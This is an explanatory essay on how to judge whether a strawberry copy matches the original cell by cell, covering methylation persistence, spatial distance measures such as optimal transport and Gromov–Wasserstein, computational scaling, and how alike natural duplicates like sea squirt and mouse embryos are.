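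Whether a gene is on or off can also change quickly. *Variability of Gene Expression Identifies Transcriptional Regulators of Early Human Embryonic Development* (Hasegawa, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) describes gene expression as all-or-nothing in individual cells, each of which has a gene on with some probability. In the model with 2 RNA copies on average, about 14 percent of cells would contain no RNA from the gene at a given moment, even though all of them were using it. "On" should therefore mean that the cell keeps the gene available for use, whether or not its RNA is present at the time of measurement. That availability depends partly on the gene's epigenetic state.

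### Marks that cells copy when they divide

The best-studied epigenetic mark is DNA methylation, a small chemical tag on the DNA letter C. At a CG site, where a C comes just before a G, the opposite strand also reads CG in the reverse direction, so both strands can carry the tag. When the cell divides, each daughter gets one old strand with its tags, and enzymes add matching tags to the new strand. Something similar happens at CHG sites, where H stands for any letter except G. CHH sites have no matching C on the opposite strand, so the cell has to tag them anew after each division.

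Methylation is hard to classify. It consists of methyl groups attached to DNA, so the condition "not molecular" ought to exclude it. But the pattern can survive many rounds of cell division, long after the cell has replaced its RNA and most of its proteins.

López, Denoyes and Bucher (2024), in *Epigenomic and transcriptomic persistence of heat stress memory in strawberry (Fragaria vesca)*, tracked such patterns in plants grown from runners. They kept nearly identical woodland strawberry seedlings at 30 °C for one week and 37 °C for the next, then moved them to a greenhouse and let them produce three generations of runner plants without further heat. They propagated unheated plants the same way, then looked for regions of DNA where methylation differed by at least 10 percent between the heated and unheated lines.

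| Plants | Regions that differed in methylation | Genes that differed in expression |
|---|---|---|
| Heated mothers | 5,607 | 10,935 |
| First runner generation | 4,912 | 1,156 |
| Second runner generation | 907 | 664 |
| Third runner generation | 813 | 23 |

Most of the differences faded, but 27 regions differed in all three runner generations. None of these had differed in the mothers, which may be partly because the team sampled the mothers as young seedlings in dishes and the daughters as greenhouse plants. López and colleagues suggest that the buds that later became runners had been exposed to the heat themselves. As expected, the type of site mattered, with 47 percent of the CG regions in the first runner generation appearing again in a later one, but only 9 percent of the CHH regions.

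These numbers compare heated lines with unheated ones, so they don't measure how much two ordinary runner plants differ. The Lombardy poplar, which people have spread across Europe as cuttings, is a better guide to that, although it is a different species. *Genome-wide methylome stability and parental effects in the worldwide distributed Lombardy poplar* reports tens of thousands of methylation differences between genetically identical trees growing side by side. At CG and CHG sites, cuttings still resembled the tree they came from after up to two growing seasons. At CHH sites, they grouped by sampling date instead. Cannabis plants within a single clonal line also have distinct methylation patterns, according to *Comparative restriction enzyme analysis of methylation (CREAM) reveals methylome variability*.

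Methylation changes far more often than DNA sequence does. *An epigenetic toolbox for conservation biologists* gives a rate of up to 1 in 10,000 per site per generation, against 1 in a billion for mutations. Cell division seems to be a main source of methylation changes. In *Accelerated growth increases the somatic epimutation rate in trees*, trees that researchers made to grow faster also accumulated these changes faster. Many divisions separate the cells at opposite ends of one strawberry, so those cells probably differ in methylation too.

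An exact methylation pattern therefore fails as a cellular feature for much the same reason as an exact protein count. But a difference at a CG site can last for years, while a difference in protein count disappears in a day or two. Whether this persistence should matter depends on the reason for including any part of the cell's interior.

### Persistence or behaviour

One possible rule is to count whatever persists after the molecules involved have been replaced. Another is to count whatever changes what the cell does later. The two rules give the same result for most of the interior.

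| Feature | Does it outlast molecular turnover? | Does it change later behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Ploidy | Yes | Probably, since it affects growth |
| Total mitochondrial volume | Yes | Yes, through the energy supply |
| Lasting on/off state of a type-defining gene | Yes | Yes |
| Position of one chloroplast | No | Hardly |
| Exact count of one protein | No | Rarely |
| The 27 methylation regions in runner plants | Yes | Not as far as anyone has seen |
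| Brief surge of a protein that starts a cell growing | No | Yes |

The rules give different answers for the last two rows. López and colleagues found 20 genes in or near the 27 lasting regions, and none of them showed a detectable difference in expression in any runner generation. A copy without these marks has an error under the persistence rule, because the error could be handed on for generations, but not under the behaviour rule.

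The surge is a real case from *Arabidopsis*. Schultheiß Araújo and colleagues cite work on ATML1, a protein that controls other genes. Fluctuations in its level determine which cells of a sepal start to become giant cells. The persistence rule discards a high level at one moment as noise, even though it settles the cell's future. The disagreement matters more for a test on a growing fruit, because by the time a strawberry is ripe, the effects of any such surge in its sepals should already show in the size and ploidy of the cells, which the criterion includes anyway.

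The persistence rule is easier to apply but counts too many differences. Every harmless mutation outlasts molecular turnover, and so do thousands of methylation differences with no known effect. The rule must also specify how long a difference has to last. RNA may last for minutes and many proteins for days, but a picked strawberry doesn't last much longer than that, so a fairly stable protein could count as permanent in a strawberry.

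The behaviour rule excludes very little, because almost any molecule affects a cell's behaviour in some way. One way to narrow it is to count a piece of the interior only if changing it would later change an outward feature, meaning the number, type, size, shape or contacts of the cells. How large a change matters is a separate question about tolerances. The narrower rule keeps ploidy and mitochondria, and drops the 27 regions unless someone finds that they affect those features.

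Whether two plants behave the same depends on the conditions of the test. López and colleagues saw no significant difference in flowering between the first runner generation from heated plants and the controls, either in the greenhouse or after a day at 37 °C. After a day at 42 °C, the plants from heated mothers produced 23 flowers on average and the controls 16. A laboratory also can't infer behaviour from methylation marks alone, since *DNA methylation dynamics during stress response in woodland strawberry (Fragaria vesca)* found that changes in methylation and in gene expression don't necessarily coincide. A rule for judging identity by behaviour therefore has to name the test conditions. For a strawberry on a plate, cool storage and room temperature would probably be enough.

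The comparison also has to specify how long the two strawberries must behave alike. For the flesh, the obvious choice is the time until the strawberry rots. Its cells stopped dividing weeks before it was ripe, so they pass no methylation marks to daughter cells, and methylation can matter only through the genes they use in their last few days. The embryos in the achenes can grow into whole plants, so their methylation could matter for much longer. In *Stable Epigenetic Variants Selected from an Induced Hypomethylated Fragaria vesca Population*, Xu, Tanino and Robinson (2016) treated woodland strawberries with a drug that removes methylation and selected the plants that flowered early. The trait passed through seed for five generations and also to runner plants. The drug acts across the genome, so the experiment doesn't identify which marks were responsible. But if the original's embryos carried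 such marks and the copy's did not, the two strawberries could behave alike until they rotted, and the difference would appear only when plants grown from their seeds flowered.

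## How can millions of cells be compared as one distance?

A distance between two strawberries has to add up the differences between their cells, which requires first deciding which cell of the copy to compare with which cell of the original. In a few animals, biologists can recognise the same cell in every individual, and some embryo studies compare each cell with the cell of the same name in another embryo. Strawberry cells have no such names, so the only way to match them is by features such as type, size and position.

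Researchers who study slices of animal tissue have the same problem. Sakalyan, Palma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling Microenvironment Trajectories on Spatial Transcriptomics with NicheFlow* that measuring gene activity destroys the tissue, so no cell in one slice has a known counterpart in the next. There are too many possible pairings to try them all. Six cells can pair with six others in 720 ways, and for a 'Tristar' fruit with 1.96 million cells, the number of pairings has about 11.5 million digits.

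A row of six cells is enough to show how the main methods differ. The original is AAABBB, three cells of type A followed by three of type B, at positions 1 to 6, measured in cell widths. The alternating copy is ABABAB at the same positions. The shifted copy is AAABBB with every cell moved 0.2 cell widths to the right.

### Counts and spacing

The simplest way to avoid the correspondence problem is to compare censuses. Statisticians call the usual distance between two censuses the total variation distance:

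d = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ is the share of the original's cells that are of type k, qₖ is the share in the copy, and the sum runs over all types. The result is the smallest share of cells that must change type for the censuses to agree. For AAAABB it is 1/6, because one cell in six has the wrong type. For the alternating copy it is 0, because a census ignores where the cells are. The result is also 0 for a copy with twice as many cells of each type, because the formula compares shares, not counts.

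Other summaries describe how cells are spaced. Park, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Analysis for AI-segmented Histopathology Images*, bring together 27 measures for cells in images of tissue. One of the best known is Ripley's K-function:

K(r) = (average number of other cells within distance r of a cell) ÷ (number of cells per unit area)

If the cells in a flat image were placed at random, K(r) would be πr². A higher value means the cells cluster, and a lower one means they are spaced apart. In a solid fruit, the density is per unit volume and the random value is 4πr³/3. Cells near the skin have neighbours on only one side, so statisticians usually correct for edges.

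The plain K-function is the same for the original and the alternating copy, because their cells occupy the same six positions. A cross-type version distinguishes them by counting only the B cells near each A cell. In the original, one of the three A cells touches a B, so the average number of B cells within one cell width is 1/3. In the alternating copy it is 5/3. Nearest-neighbour statistics also distinguish the two rows, since the distance from an A cell to the closest B averages 2 cell widths in the original and 1 in the copy.

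These statistics pool the distances without recording which cells they belong to. For example, a row with cells at positions 0, 1, 4, 10, 12 and 17 has the same 15 distances between pairs of cells as a row with cells at 0, 1, 8, 11, 13 and 17. Without edge corrections, their K-functions are therefore the same, but the rows don't match, even if one of them is flipped. Their nearest-neighbour distances differ at only one cell.

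Such statistics can be matched deliberately without copying the original layout of cells. In *Topology-Guided Multi-Class Cell Context Generation for Digital Pathology*, Abousamra, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained a program that takes a layout of cells from a tissue image and generates a new one with similar cross-type K-functions and similar gaps. They wanted extra images for training other software, so having the cells in new places was an advantage. A strawberry that passed a test based on these statistics might have the same texture as the original without being a copy.

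### The least total movement

Optimal transport finds a correspondence by looking for the cheapest one. If both objects have n cells, the distance is

T = min (1/n) Σ c(i, j)

The sum runs over every cell i of the original and its partner j in the copy, and the minimum is over all correspondences. The function c(i, j) can be the distance between the two cells, with partners restricted to cells of the same type.

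In the alternating copy, the A cells at positions 1, 2 and 3 can pair with those at 1, 3 and 5, moving 0, 1 and 2 cell widths. The B cells at 4, 5 and 6 can pair with those at 2, 4 and 6, moving 2, 1 and 0. The total distance is 6 cell widths, an average of 1 per cell, and no other pairing has a smaller total.

Another correspondence also gives a total of 6. Four cells could stay in place while the A at position 2 pairs with the A at 5, and the B at 5 with the B at 2. More than one correspondence can therefore produce the same distance. Many programs square the length of each move before adding, which would break this tie in favour of several short moves (a total of 10) over two long ones (18). They then take the square root of the average so that the triangle inequality still holds.

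Optimal transport can also compare objects with different numbers of cells, because it lets a cell split its weight between several partners. This means a copy can get a low score even with the wrong number of cells. Suppose a copy replaces each cell in the row with two cells of the same type and half the width. Each original cell splits its weight between two partners only a quarter of a cell width away, so the copy scores 0.25 despite having twice as many cells. A criterion therefore needs a separate check on cell number or a penalty for each surplus cell.

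An average can also hide large errors. If 1 percent of the cells were ten cell widths out of place and the rest were exactly in place, the average would be only 0.1 cell widths. Reporting the largest moves alongside the average would reveal these errors.

Transport doesn't keep neighbours together, either. *Domain Elastic Transform* (2026) raises this problem with PASTE, a program that aligns tissue slices by matching both position and gene activity. PASTE can be good at finding similar cells, but it doesn't require cells that touch in one slice to have partners that touch in the other.

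### Lining up the strawberries

Before alignment, the shifted copy's distance from the original is 0.2, because every cell is 0.2 cell widths from its counterpart. Sliding the whole row back reduces the distance to 0. This step is called registration, and without it a perfect copy would fail if it lay in a different place on the plate. The alternating copy's distance is still 1 after registration, because no slide or half-turn reduces it.

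A program can combine registration with transport by searching for the rotation and slide that make T as small as possible. Soubrier, Woollard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Procrustes distances* that this is hard because neither the best rotation nor the correspondence is known at the start. The best rotation is easy to work out once the correspondence is known, and finding the correspondence is an ordinary transport problem once the rotation is known. Programs can alternate between the two, but the result depends on the starting guess. With a fruit as round as a strawberry, many different rotations may look nearly right at first.

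The distance also depends on which transformations registration allows. *Hierarchical Refinement* (Halmos, Gold and colleagues, 2025) compared brain slices from different mice after an affine transformation, which can stretch and slant a slice as well as turn it. This is reasonable for two animals whose brains differ in size, but if a copy of a strawberry were 10 percent too long, the transformation could shrink it to match the original, and the distance would miss the error.

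Bending the slices removes even more of the difference. *INST-Align* (2026) aligns tissue slices by deforming them smoothly and measures the result with the Chamfer distance, which is based on how far each point lies from the nearest point in the other slice. On mouse embryos, this distance fell from 235.5 with an earlier method to 11.9, while scores for matching the right kinds of tissue stayed comparable. This is useful for finding corresponding tissues, but a test of identity might need to measure some of the distance that the deformation removed.

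The strawberry test should therefore allow only rotations and slides. If a soft fruit has sagged on the plate, a program could straighten it, but the test should then count the amount of bending as a feature with its own tolerance.

### Distances inside each strawberry

Gromov–Wasserstein distance doesn't need registration, because it never compares a position in one object with a position in the other. It compares the distances inside the two objects. For equal numbers of cells, one version is

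GW = min (1/n²) Σ [d(i, i′) − d(j, j′)]²

Here i and i′ are two cells of the original, j and j′ are their partners, and d is the distance between two cells of the same object. The sum covers every pair of cells, and the minimum is again over all correspondences. Unlike the K-function, this formula keeps track of which cells each distance belongs to, so it would distinguish the two rows with the same 15 distances.

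Houry, Feydy and Vialard (2026), in *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms*, state that the result is zero exactly when some correspondence preserves every internal distance. The shifted copy therefore scores zero without registration. The alternating copy also scores zero, because the formula has no term for cell type. The review *Unleashing the power of computational insights* (2025) covers "fused" versions among methods for aligning tissue. These versions add a penalty for differences between the paired cells, so the alternating copy would no longer score zero if mismatched types were penalized.

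A mirror-image strawberry also scores zero. If every cell is paired with its own reflection, the distance between any two cells equals the distance between their reflections, so every bracket in the formula is zero. A sum of squares can't be negative, so no other correspondence gives a lower score. Paired cells also have the same type, so a fused version, which compares cell types as well, still gives zero.

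The distances between cells cannot distinguish an arrangement from its mirror image. For example, suppose one cell sits at a corner and three others are 1, 2 and 3 cell widths from it, in three perpendicular directions. The mirror image has the same six distances between cells, but no rotation turns one arrangement into the other, just as no rotation turns a left glove into a right one.

Soubrier and colleagues fix this by adding a term that changes when an object is reflected. Three directions in space span a box, whose signed volume is positive if the directions are right-handed and negative if they are left-handed. For the four cells, the signed volume is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, and for their reflection it is −6. The new distance compares pairs of cells and also the signed volumes for triples of cells, measured from the centre of each object. Transport after registration can also detect the mirror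 image if the registration excludes reflections.

Many programs use squared distances for d, which makes the calculation easier but gives far more weight to cells that are far apart. A 'Tristar' fruit is about 125 cells across. If two cells that should be 100 cell widths apart are placed 0.1 cell widths too far apart, the squared distance rises by about 20, which adds about 400 to the sum. The same error between two touching cells raises the squared distance by 0.21 and adds 0.044. Houry and colleagues developed a faster method that also works with other kinds of distance, including unsquared distance, which would treat these two errors alike.

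Their experiments also show how a program can settle on the wrong correspondence. They matched two poses of a human figure from 500 random starting points and got 25 different answers. The correct alignment was the most common answer, but the wrong ones swapped parts of the body, such as left and right limbs. In a related test, they guided the program by marking five matching points on the head, hands and feet. For a strawberry, an analyst might mark the tip, the centre of the cap and a few distinctive achenes.

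### Contacts and holes

The graph edit distance between two contact graphs is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other, where an edit adds or removes a cell or a link, or changes a cell's type. In the original row, four of the five links join cells of the same type. In the alternating copy, none do. The edit distance is still only 2, because changing the types of the cells at positions 2 and 5 turns the original into the copy.

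Comparing contacts is easier if an analyst already has a correspondence between the cells. For each pair of touching cells in the original, the program checks whether their partners in the copy also touch. The result depends on the correspondence. If each cell in the original row is paired with the cell at the same position in the alternating copy, all five contacts survive, but two cells have partners of the wrong type. If the A cells are paired in order and the B cells are paired in order, every type matches, but none of the contacts survive.

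A contact graph can't reveal squashing or mirroring. Counting each cell's neighbours takes less computation than editing a graph, but it discards even more information. *Persistent entropy* (Atienza, Escudero and colleagues, 2019) discusses earlier work in which researchers used these counts to compare wing tissue from fruit-fly larvae with an artificial tiling and found no significant difference. Atienza and colleagues did find a significant difference using persistent homology, a tool from topology.

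A persistence diagram records gaps in an arrangement of cells. Imaginary balls grow at the same rate from the centre of each cell. Neighbouring balls merge, rings of balls enclose holes, and eventually the balls fill the holes. The diagram plots each hole as a point, using the radius at which it appears and the radius at which it fills. A strawberry with a hollow centre would have a hole that lasts much longer than any hole in a solid one.

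Comparing two diagrams is another transport problem, with holes in place of cells. The program pairs the holes so that the total difference between paired holes is as small as possible, and any hole left over pairs with a dummy hole that closes as soon as it opens. Diagrams omit cell type, so Abousamra and colleagues also recorded which types of cell surround each hole. Diagrams also omit each hole's location, so if a large air gap near the tip swapped places with a small one near the cap, the diagram might hardly change.

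Atienza and colleagues reduced each diagram to a single number, its persistent entropy. If ℓᵢ is how long feature i lasts as the balls grow, and L is the sum of all these lifetimes, then

entropy = −Σ (ℓᵢ/L) log(ℓᵢ/L)

Dividing by L makes the result independent of scale. With 245 cells from each image, the team could use it to distinguish chick tissue from fruit-fly wing tissue, but not two stages of the fly wing 24 hours apart. The sum L, which depends on scale, differed between the two stages, so the cells probably had a similar arrangement but different sizes. A test comparing strawberries would have to detect that difference.

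The table gives the results for the two six-cell copies and a mirror-image strawberry.

| Method | Alternating copy | Shifted copy | Mirror-image strawberry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census distance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in average number of B cells within one width of an A | 4/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal transport, with matching types | 1 cell width | 0.2, or 0 after registration | Above 0 if registration excludes reflections |
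| Gromov–Wasserstein, without types | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Graph edit distance | 2 edits | 0 | 0 |
| Persistence diagrams, without types | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Weighing one feature against another

A cell can be wrong in several ways at once, and the errors come in different units. One way to combine them is to give each feature a weight:

cost = w₁ × (distance moved) + w₂ × (difference in volume) + w₃ × (1 if the types differ, 0 if they match)

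If the weights are left out, the units determine how much each feature counts. With position in micrometres and volume in cubic micrometres, a position error of a whole cell width would add 225 to the total, while a 5 percent error in volume would add 300,000. The distance would then measure little except volume. Dividing each error by the feature's typical size or spread removes the units, but it is still a choice of weights.

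The penalty for a wrong type can depend on which two types are confused. *FlashSinkhorn* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines squared distance with a table of penalties for each pair of labels. For a strawberry, such a table could set a smaller penalty for confusing cortex with pith than for confusing cortex with a vein.

Changing the weights can reverse which copy is closer. Consider a stretched copy of the six-cell row, AAABBB with its cells 1.4 cell widths apart, at positions 0, 1.4, 2.8, 4.2, 5.6 and 7. Every type is right, and the average move is 0.6 cell widths. Now suppose that a cell may pair with one of the wrong type for a charge of w cell widths. The alternating copy has two cells of the wrong type, so relabelling them costs 2w in total, or w/3 per cell. (Above w = 3, moving cells is cheaper, and the cost stays at 1.)

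| Charge for a wrong type | Alternating copy | Stretched copy | Closer to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell width | 0.33 | 0.6 | Alternating |
| 1.8 cell widths | 0.6 | 0.6 | Tie |
| 2.4 cell widths | 0.8 | 0.6 | Stretched |

Neither copy changed between rows of the table. Someone who cares mainly about tissue layout would probably prefer the stretched copy, while someone who cares about exact positions might prefer the alternating one.

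The weights can also change which parts are matched with each other. Sakalyan and colleagues match small regions of tissue between slices using one weight that trades position against gene activity. A high setting favours matching regions with similar gene activity, and a low one favours matching regions in similar places. The researchers say there is no established notion of the best cost function for this purpose, which leaves open whether any set of weights could be the right one.

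Keeping the parts separate avoids some of this. Tsuruyama (2026), in *Spatial—Molecular Information Analysis Based on Histopathological Geometry*, measured how far 567 cells in five images of lung cancer departed from a random arrangement. The total was 0.1267, on a scale from information theory. Of this, 0.0965 came from the cells' positions relative to the tumour's edge, and 0.0302 from how the share of cells carrying a certain protein changed with distance from that edge. Another tissue could have the same total with these two values swapped.

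Setting a separate tolerance for each of a strawberry's features has a similar advantage, because if a copy has to pass all of them, accurate positions can't make up for wrong cell types. Separate tolerances are better than a weighted sum for a pass-or-fail test, but they can't always rank two copies, because one may be better on volume and the other on contacts.

### Two million cells

Most of these methods are easy to run on a row of six cells. In a 'Tristar' fruit, the census is still easy, and so are spacing statistics over short distances, because the program only has to check the cells near each one. Finding a correspondence is much harder, because two strawberries with two million cells each have 4 trillion possible pairs of cells. Storing a mismatch score for each pair would alone take about 16 terabytes.

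The running time of standard exact methods for optimal transport grows roughly with the cube of the number of cells. Two million cells would take about 8 billion billion steps, or 250 years at a billion steps a second. *Not-So-Optimal Transport Flows for 3D Point Cloud Generation* (2025) reports that one of these methods, the Hungarian algorithm, scales poorly above about 10,000 points.

The most common shortcut is the Sinkhorn algorithm, which lets each cell spread its weight over many partners and adjusts the weights in rounds until each cell's weights add up to the correct total. Its running time grows with the square of the number of cells. The resulting match is blurred. When Halmos and colleagues matched 1,024 points to 1,024 others, Sinkhorn linked each point to more than 600 partners on average, though many of the links carried very little weight.

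Ye and colleagues sped up Sinkhorn on graphics processors by calculating costs in small blocks instead of storing the full table. Their method works with squared distances and a table of type charges, but not with plain distances. Ten rounds on 10,000 points took 8.2 milliseconds. If the time grew in proportion to the number of pairs, ten rounds for two million cells would take about five and a half minutes, and a hundred rounds about an hour. The largest tests they report had about 60,000 points, so this is a long extrapolation.

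Halmos and colleagues' method, Hierarchical Refinement, produces a one-to-one correspondence. It splits the original and the copy into two parts each, matching each part of the original with a part of the copy, then splits each matched pair in the same way until every part is a single point. It has matched two sets of 1,048,576 points in a plane, each about half the number of cells in a 'Tristar' fruit. Its memory use grows in proportion to the number of points, and its running time grows slightly faster. It would find the best correspondence if every split were optimal, but in practice the splits are approximate. It also requires the original and the copy to have equal numbers of points.

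The team tested it on two brain slices with roughly 84,000 spots each, using only the spots' positions. They then checked whether paired spots had similar activity in five genes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.81, and two coarser methods scored no more than 0.33.

Two other results don't help much here, although they look even better. *A deterministic near-linear time approximation scheme for geometric transportation* (2022) gives a method whose running time grows almost in proportion to the number of points n, and it guarantees a total distance at most 1 + ε times the true minimum. But in three dimensions the running time is also proportional to 1/ε⁵. For a 1 percent guarantee, that factor is 10 billion, and with the formula's other terms the total exceeds n³ for two million cells. Lévy (2024), in *Large-scale semi-discrete optimal transport with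 distributed Voronoi diagrams*, handles 100 million points or more, but matches them to a uniform density that models the early universe, not to another set of points.

Gromov–Wasserstein distance is even harder to compute because it compares pairs of cells in one object with pairs in the other. Finding the true minimum is NP-hard in general, as is computing graph edit distance, so no known method is fast in every case. Houry and colleagues matched two surfaces of 177,000 points each in about six minutes on a laptop, though their program could stop at a match that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. If the time grew with the square of the number of points, two million points per surface would take about 13 hours.

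These approximations can still show that a copy passes. Transport distance is the smallest total mismatch over all full correspondences, so the total mismatch of any one of them is at least as large as the true distance. If a program finds one whose total is within the tolerance, the copy passes, even if a better one exists. If it doesn't find one, the copy may still be good. A census can sometimes show that a copy fails. If 10 percent of the cells would have to change type for the censuses to agree, every correspondence includes the type penalty for at least 10 percent of the cells. When that penalty alone exceeds the tolerance, the copy fails without any search.

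Cells are easiest to match when the copy is very good. If, after registration, every cell in the copy is off from its proper place by less than half the smallest spacing between cells, then the nearest cell in the original is always its true counterpart, and pairing each cell with its nearest one gives the lowest possible total movement. A program can find these pairs quickly, even for two million cells, by searching a small region around each cell. Slower methods are needed mainly to measure how much a poor copy differs from the original.

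## How alike are organisms that nature builds from the same genome?

A nearly perfect copy is easy to match cell by cell, but natural duplicates may be less exact. Comparing them shows how alike organisms can grow when nobody controls their individual cells. The ideal study would raise genetically identical individuals in the same conditions and compare every cell, but real studies fall short of this in different ways. Laboratory roundworms are close to genetically identical because they usually fertilise themselves and their strains are heavily inbred. Most other studies compare animals that merely belong to the same species.

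### Animals whose cells have names

The roundworm *C. elegans* has an invariant cell lineage, meaning that its fertilised egg goes through the same pattern of divisions in every animal. An adult hermaphrodite has 959 cells, not counting eggs and sperm. Biologists have named each cell by its descent, so they can match the cells of two worms by name, pairing ABp in one with ABp in the other.

Sea squirts, which are marine filter feeders, also have invariant lineages early in life. In *Embryonic cells communicate to organise themselves* (Cailloce, 2020), the embryologist Patrick Lemaire says that a biologist can name a cell and find it in exactly the same place in every specimen. His team measured how closely this holds in *Contact area–dependent cell communication and the morphological invariance of ascidian embryogenesis* (Guignard, Fiúza et al., 2020). They imaged ten live embryos every two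 minutes until the nervous system had begun to form, and used software to trace the outline of every cell and follow it through its divisions.

The cells did not grow, die or trade neighbours during this period. In all ten embryos, 75 percent of cells shared at least 80 percent of their neighbours. A cell with ten neighbours in one embryo would usually have at least eight of them in another. The area of contact between two named cells varied by less than 20 percent.

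These embryos were not clones, and a shared genome can't be the whole explanation for their likeness. Guignard and colleagues point out that sea squirt species that diverged 400 million years ago still have embryos with the same geometry, although their genomes are now very different. They think the reason is how the cells communicate. A sea squirt cell gets its signals from the cells it touches, and the strength of a signal depends on the area of contact, so a cell with the wrong area of contact may turn into the wrong tissue. When the team deformed embryos, this did affect what some cells became.

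Even sea squirt embryos vary in places. In *Developmental stereotypy assessment in ascidian embryos*, Jammoul, Biazus and colleagues (2024) found a few cells that divide in different directions in different embryos. *Automated cell naming reveals reproducible and variable features of ascidian embryogenesis* (2025) follows named cells in eight embryos up to about the 700-cell stage and also finds local variation in the timing and direction of divisions. Later in development, 40 cells from the two sides of the embryo slot together, in a partly random order, into a single row that stiffens the tail.

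The left and right halves of one embryo are better natural duplicates than two embryos, since they share a genome, an age and an environment. Sladitschek and colleagues compared left–right pairs to study gene expression noise, and the pairs matched closely overall. Separate embryos differed much more, because small differences in timing put them at different stages. These results concern RNA, not the shapes of cells, but differences in timing would affect any comparison of growing objects. The halves are also mirror images, so they would fail a test that forbids reflection, however well their cells matched.

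### Roundworms and salps

Roundworms are somewhat less regular than sea squirts, even though adult roundworms have a fixed number of cells. Azuma, Okada and Onami filmed 52 embryos for two hours each, starting from the two-cell stage (*Systematic analysis of cell morphodynamics in C. elegans early embryogenesis*, 2023). They marked the nuclei and cell membranes with fluorescent proteins and took an image every 30 seconds. All the embryos later hatched, so the differences between them were compatible with normal development.

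The team measured the difference between two counterpart cells with volumes V₁ and V₂ as

|V₁ − V₂| ÷ (V₁ + V₂)

The table compares the worms with the sea squirts that Guignard and colleagues imaged. The first two rows are for the same early generation of cells.

| Measure | Roundworm | Sea squirt |
|---|---|---|
| Typical volume difference, by the formula above | 5.1% | Below 5% |
| Cells sharing at least 80% of their neighbours | 88% | Nearly 100% |
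| Largest embryo compared with the smallest | 1.42 times the volume | Up to twice the size |
| Number of cells | Invariant | Varies by about 2% |

The volume figures understate the differences between cells because the formula divides by the sum of the two volumes rather than their average. Cells of 95 and 105 units score 5 percent, although they differ by 10 percent of their average volume. The hypothetical 5 percent tolerance in the first section would therefore rule out most pairs of counterpart cells in these worms, even though the worms are among the most regular animals known.

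Azuma and colleagues also had to remove differences in volume and cell lifespan before they could study others. They scaled the embryos to the same volume and stretched or shortened each cell's record in time so that all cells appeared to live equally long. A strawberry test would have to leave out this rescaling, just as it has to rule out stretching during registration.

How similar the worms' cell contacts appear can depend heavily on the measure. The team compared contacts between 47 named cells in all 52 embryos. More than half of the contacts were missing in at least one embryo, so the embryos would look inconsistent in a graph that counts every contact equally. But these variable contacts were small and brief, and together made up less than 5 percent of the total contact area, so the embryos look almost the same when the graph weights each contact by its area.

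Some of the variation was measurement error. Azuma and colleagues attributed a quarter of the variable contacts to differences in when cells divide. They checked a sample of 23 of the others by hand and found that 13 came from differences in how the cells were arranged and ten from software errors. If the sample is typical, about a third of all the variable contacts were measurement errors.

At this stage, worm cells are known to send seven signals that require touch, and the contacts for all seven formed in every embryo old enough to check. Worms seem to control the contacts they need for development, while many of the others vary by chance.

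The volumes also varied more with each generation of cells. Azuma and colleagues stopped at fewer than 100 cells, partway through development, so they could not tell whether the variation shrinks again later. An earlier study in worms had found that variation in cell positions does shrink again later.

Salps, free-swimming relatives of the sea squirts, help test whether this regularity is common to the whole group. Lebel, Alié and colleagues collected two species at sea and reconstructed their early embryos in three dimensions (*Comparative embryogenesis of two salp species reveals rogue development and evolutionary divergence*, 2026). The position, volume and shape of the embryonic cells were similar within each species but differed between the two. In *Salpa fusiformis*, all the cells form left–right pairs, while *Thalia democratica* has a few unpaired cells along the midline.

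This evidence is weaker than the worm study's because it comes from only three or four embryos at each stage. The cells in *Thalia* also varied more in size at the 12- to 13-cell stage than at the four-cell stage. The two sides of a *Salpa* embryo sometimes looked different for a while because one side had divided before the other, so even the halves of one animal may not match if compared at the wrong moment.

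It is also unclear which cells belong to the object in a salp embryo. From the eight-cell stage, cells from the mother move in between the embryo's own cells, divide, and separate the embryo's cells into groups. At least some of the mother's cells later die. A criterion that counted only cells with the embryo's genome would leave out cells that hold much of the embryo's structure in place. A strawberry has the reverse arrangement, with embryos sitting on the mother's tissue.

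### Eight mouse cells and 13 packings

Mammal embryos have no fixed lineage, and their cells don't divide in step. In *Temporal variability and cell mechanics control robustness in mammalian embryogenesis*, Fabrèges, Corominas Murtra and colleagues (2024) found that the four cells of a mouse embryo took between 30 minutes and three and a half hours to become eight, depending on the embryo. The cells didn't seem to correct these differences. When the team transplanted a cell into an embryo of a different age, both the transplanted cell and the host's cells kept to their own schedules.

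The embryos nevertheless became more alike during the eight-cell stage. The team described each cell with 63 numbers for its shape and position, so an eight-cell embryo had 504. They took 946 three-dimensional images of 29 embryos and calculated the distance between each of the 446,985 pairs of images. The distances tended to fall as the embryos got older, but the correlation was weak (−0.228), with age accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in distance.

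The trend was clearer when the team looked at which cells touched. Sticky spheres can sit together in infinitely many ways, but for eight spheres only 13 arrangements are rigid. Eight spheres have 24 position coordinates, three each. Sliding the whole group accounts for three of these and turning it accounts for another three, which leaves 18 ways for the spheres to move relative to one another. Each contact fixes the distance between two centres and so removes one of the 18. With 18 contacts in suitable places, the spheres can't move relative to one another without pulling touching spheres apart or squashing them.

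This makes each packing a discrete class instead of a region in a continuum. Pushing a sphere slightly in a rigid packing takes energy, and the sphere returns when the push ends. To move from one packing to another, the group has to break a contact before it can form a new one, so an energy barrier separates the two and no arrangement between them is stable. Real cells are soft, so Fabrèges and colleagues assigned each embryo to the rigid packing whose contacts were closest to its own, or classified it as non-rigid.

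Many embryos began the eight-cell stage non-rigid, and nearly all ended it in one of the 13 packings. Two packings, labelled D2d and Cs(2) after their symmetry, became much more common than the rest, at about 30 percent each. The distance between embryos in the same packing stayed roughly constant, so the overall convergence came mostly from embryos switching into D2d, the packing whose members differ least from one another.

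For hard sticky spheres, all 13 packings have the same energy, so something else must favour D2d. Mouse cells pull tightly together at this stage, a process called compaction, and the team modelled them as soap bubbles that settle into the shape with the least surface energy. In the simulations, D2d had the lowest energy, followed by Cs(2). Small random movements help the cells cross the barriers between packings. In real embryos, D2d was absent when compaction was weakest and reached 70 percent when it was strongest. Embryos that lacked the mother's copy of a gene needed for compaction stayed mostly non-rigid and didn't converge.

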